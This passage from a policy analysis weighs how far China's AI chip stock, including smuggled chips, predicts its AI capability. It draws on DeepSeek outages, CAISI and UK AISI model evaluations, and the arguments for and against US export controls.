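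A larger stock can also support more competing labs and run more AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision), both of which IFP lists among the benefits of America's lead in computing power. If one H100e could keep ten agents working (an invented figure), 290,000 H100e would run 2.9 million agents and 1.6 million would run 16 million. A real calculation would have to consider memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed. But if agents can do the work of skilled employees, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a difference of 13 million agents would matter far more than one training run.

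Spare chips can also partly make up for a weaker model. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes gave K3 ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it succeeded once. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is:

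1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

A real company might notice the first few attempts and block the rest. The simulated network had no defenders.

China's chip supply doesn't limit how many people can use Chinese AI, because anyone can run a published model on their own hardware. In early 2025, American cloud companies began offering DeepSeek's models, which reduced the load on DeepSeek's own servers, according to Goujon and colleagues. A chip shortage would do more to limit uses that a Chinese company or the Chinese state wants to keep under its own control.

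### Outages and usage limits

A government can also look for signs that Chinese labs are short of chips, such as the service problems in DeepSeek's own status records. Between 27 December 2024 and 24 February 2025, the service that connects other companies' software to DeepSeek's models ran at full performance 93.66% of the time, falling short for a total of almost four days. Goujon and colleagues blamed DeepSeek's limited computing capacity, which couldn't handle the rush of new users after R1 came out.

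A reader's comment on a page of the Asia Society, an American non-profit, claims that developers had been running into DeepSeek's usage limits for months and that Zhipu was restricting sign-ups. The comment gives no source, but customers of the two companies could easily confirm or refute it. Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had said it planned to fill gaps in its models' knowledge by "scaling up the pre-training compute". That suggests DeepSeek had been training with less computing power than it wanted, though the same is probably true of every leading lab.

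These signs are ambiguous because a shortage depends on demand as well as supply. A lab with 50,000 chips and 100 million users may have to ration its service more strictly than a lab with 5,000 chips and a million users. It may also limit its users to save chips for research, as SemiAnalysis believes DeepSeek did. Shortages can also affect the whole industry. Epoch AI expects a general shortage of computing power to raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. Usage limits in China would therefore be stronger evidence of a small chip supply there if American services had none at the time.

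Low prices don't show that a lab has plenty of chips. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, less than 4% of OpenAI's price for o1. Nebius, a cloud company outside China, offered the same model for $2.40, so Goujon and colleagues reasoned that R1 was cheap to run rather than subsidized.

Rationing is decent evidence that a lab has no chips to spare for its customers, but a government can't use it to work out how many chips the lab has.

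### Testing the models directly

A government that mainly wants to know how good Chinese AI is can test the models directly instead of estimating chip stockpiles. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for this testing. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI used a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, then chooses the scores that best fit all the results:

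probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

After rescaling, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task V4-Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own test results suggested a much smaller gap of about two months. The difference comes from the choice of tests. V4-Pro scored 90% on a public set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On a private programming test written by CAISI, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5. A lab can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, far more easily than on private ones. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and might prefer to find that China is behind, but other people can download V4-Pro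 and test it themselves.

These tests also show that chips only loosely predict a model's ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable as an American model from December 2025. CAISI had earlier matched V4-Pro with one from August. But the newest Z.ai models that Unemployment Labs could read had started training on Hopper chips, while V4-Pro matches the newer Blackwell generation. Z.ai had two more months to work on its model and may have used more chips, but ranking the two labs by chip generation would have put them in the wrong order.

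Testers also disagree with one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute's estimate concerns hacking skills, while CAISI's covers five subjects.

The disagreement over Kimi K3 was wider. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and other user interfaces. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But in the simulated network attack, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5.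 Both findings can be right, because a model that excels at web design can still be mediocre at hacking. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's weaker hacking result.

In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3%. That is hard to compare with a gap in months, because a lab can take a week or a year to gain the last few points on a test.

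Even with these disagreements, test results measure an AI's ability far more precisely than a series of guesses based on chip estimates. Researchers can also settle many of the disagreements by running more tests.

### When a lab publishes nothing

Tests work best on models whose weights the lab has published. CAISI could run any test it wanted on GLM-5.2 because it ran the model on its own servers. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed K3 in July 2026, Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few of their tests. If a lab offers no public access, outsiders can't test the model or look for a chip's fingerprint in its weights.

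A lab might keep its best model private to use in its own research, or because the government asked it to. The best published model therefore shows the least a country's labs can do, and their private models may be months ahead. CAISI's eight-month gap is between public models, so the gap between the private models that matter most to an intelligence agency could be larger or smaller.

Chip estimates are most useful for putting a rough limit on how large a secret project could be, though that limit is very loose. A private run ten times the size of K3's would need about 75,000 H100e, which is a quarter of Epoch's low estimate of the smuggled stock and a twentieth of its high estimate. A government that trusted the low estimate might expect such a project to disrupt the rest of the Chinese industry through higher chip prices or long waits for rented capacity. If the high estimate were right,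 the project might have little effect on the industry.

### Leaky or effective?

Since nobody can narrow the range much, people on both sides of the export-control debate can use either end of it.

| Smuggled stock | Argument for tighter controls | Argument for looser controls |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Smugglers are using gaps that Washington should close | China gets the chips anyway, so American companies might as well sell them |
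| Small | The controls work and should stay | Chinese labs have nearly caught up without many banned chips, so the controls achieve little |

Knowing the size of the stock isn't enough to decide between these arguments, because they also depend on how many chips China would have without the controls. Controls that let through 660,000 H100e are leaky, but they are still effective if Chinese companies would otherwise have bought several million. For chips made in 2026, IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would cut America's lead in computing power from at least 21-fold to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold, depending partly on how much China wanted to buy.

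The controls also seem to be holding back China's own chip production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) makes the opposite case, that scarcity probably pushed Chinese labs to invent more efficient methods and that China's chip industry sped up as the controls tightened. The first claim is plausible, since DeepSeek did a lot of work to get around the H800's weak connections. The second is mostly a correlation, because China had planned for years to make its own chips and demand for AI chips was rising fast everywhere. Goujon and colleagues wrote that American policymakers had already accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as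 a downside of the controls.

Goujon and colleagues also described a prediction that could have tested the policy. In early 2025 US export-control officials expected Chinese labs to fall further behind as Blackwells spread through American data centres. By mid-2026 the British institute had found that the gap between open and closed models was narrowing, which seems to contradict the prediction. However, at least four Chinese labs had apparently used Blackwells by November, so their progress might show either that labs can keep up without the newest chips or that these labs kept up because they had them. To tell which, a government would need to know which labs had Blackwells and when, which a national total doesn't show.
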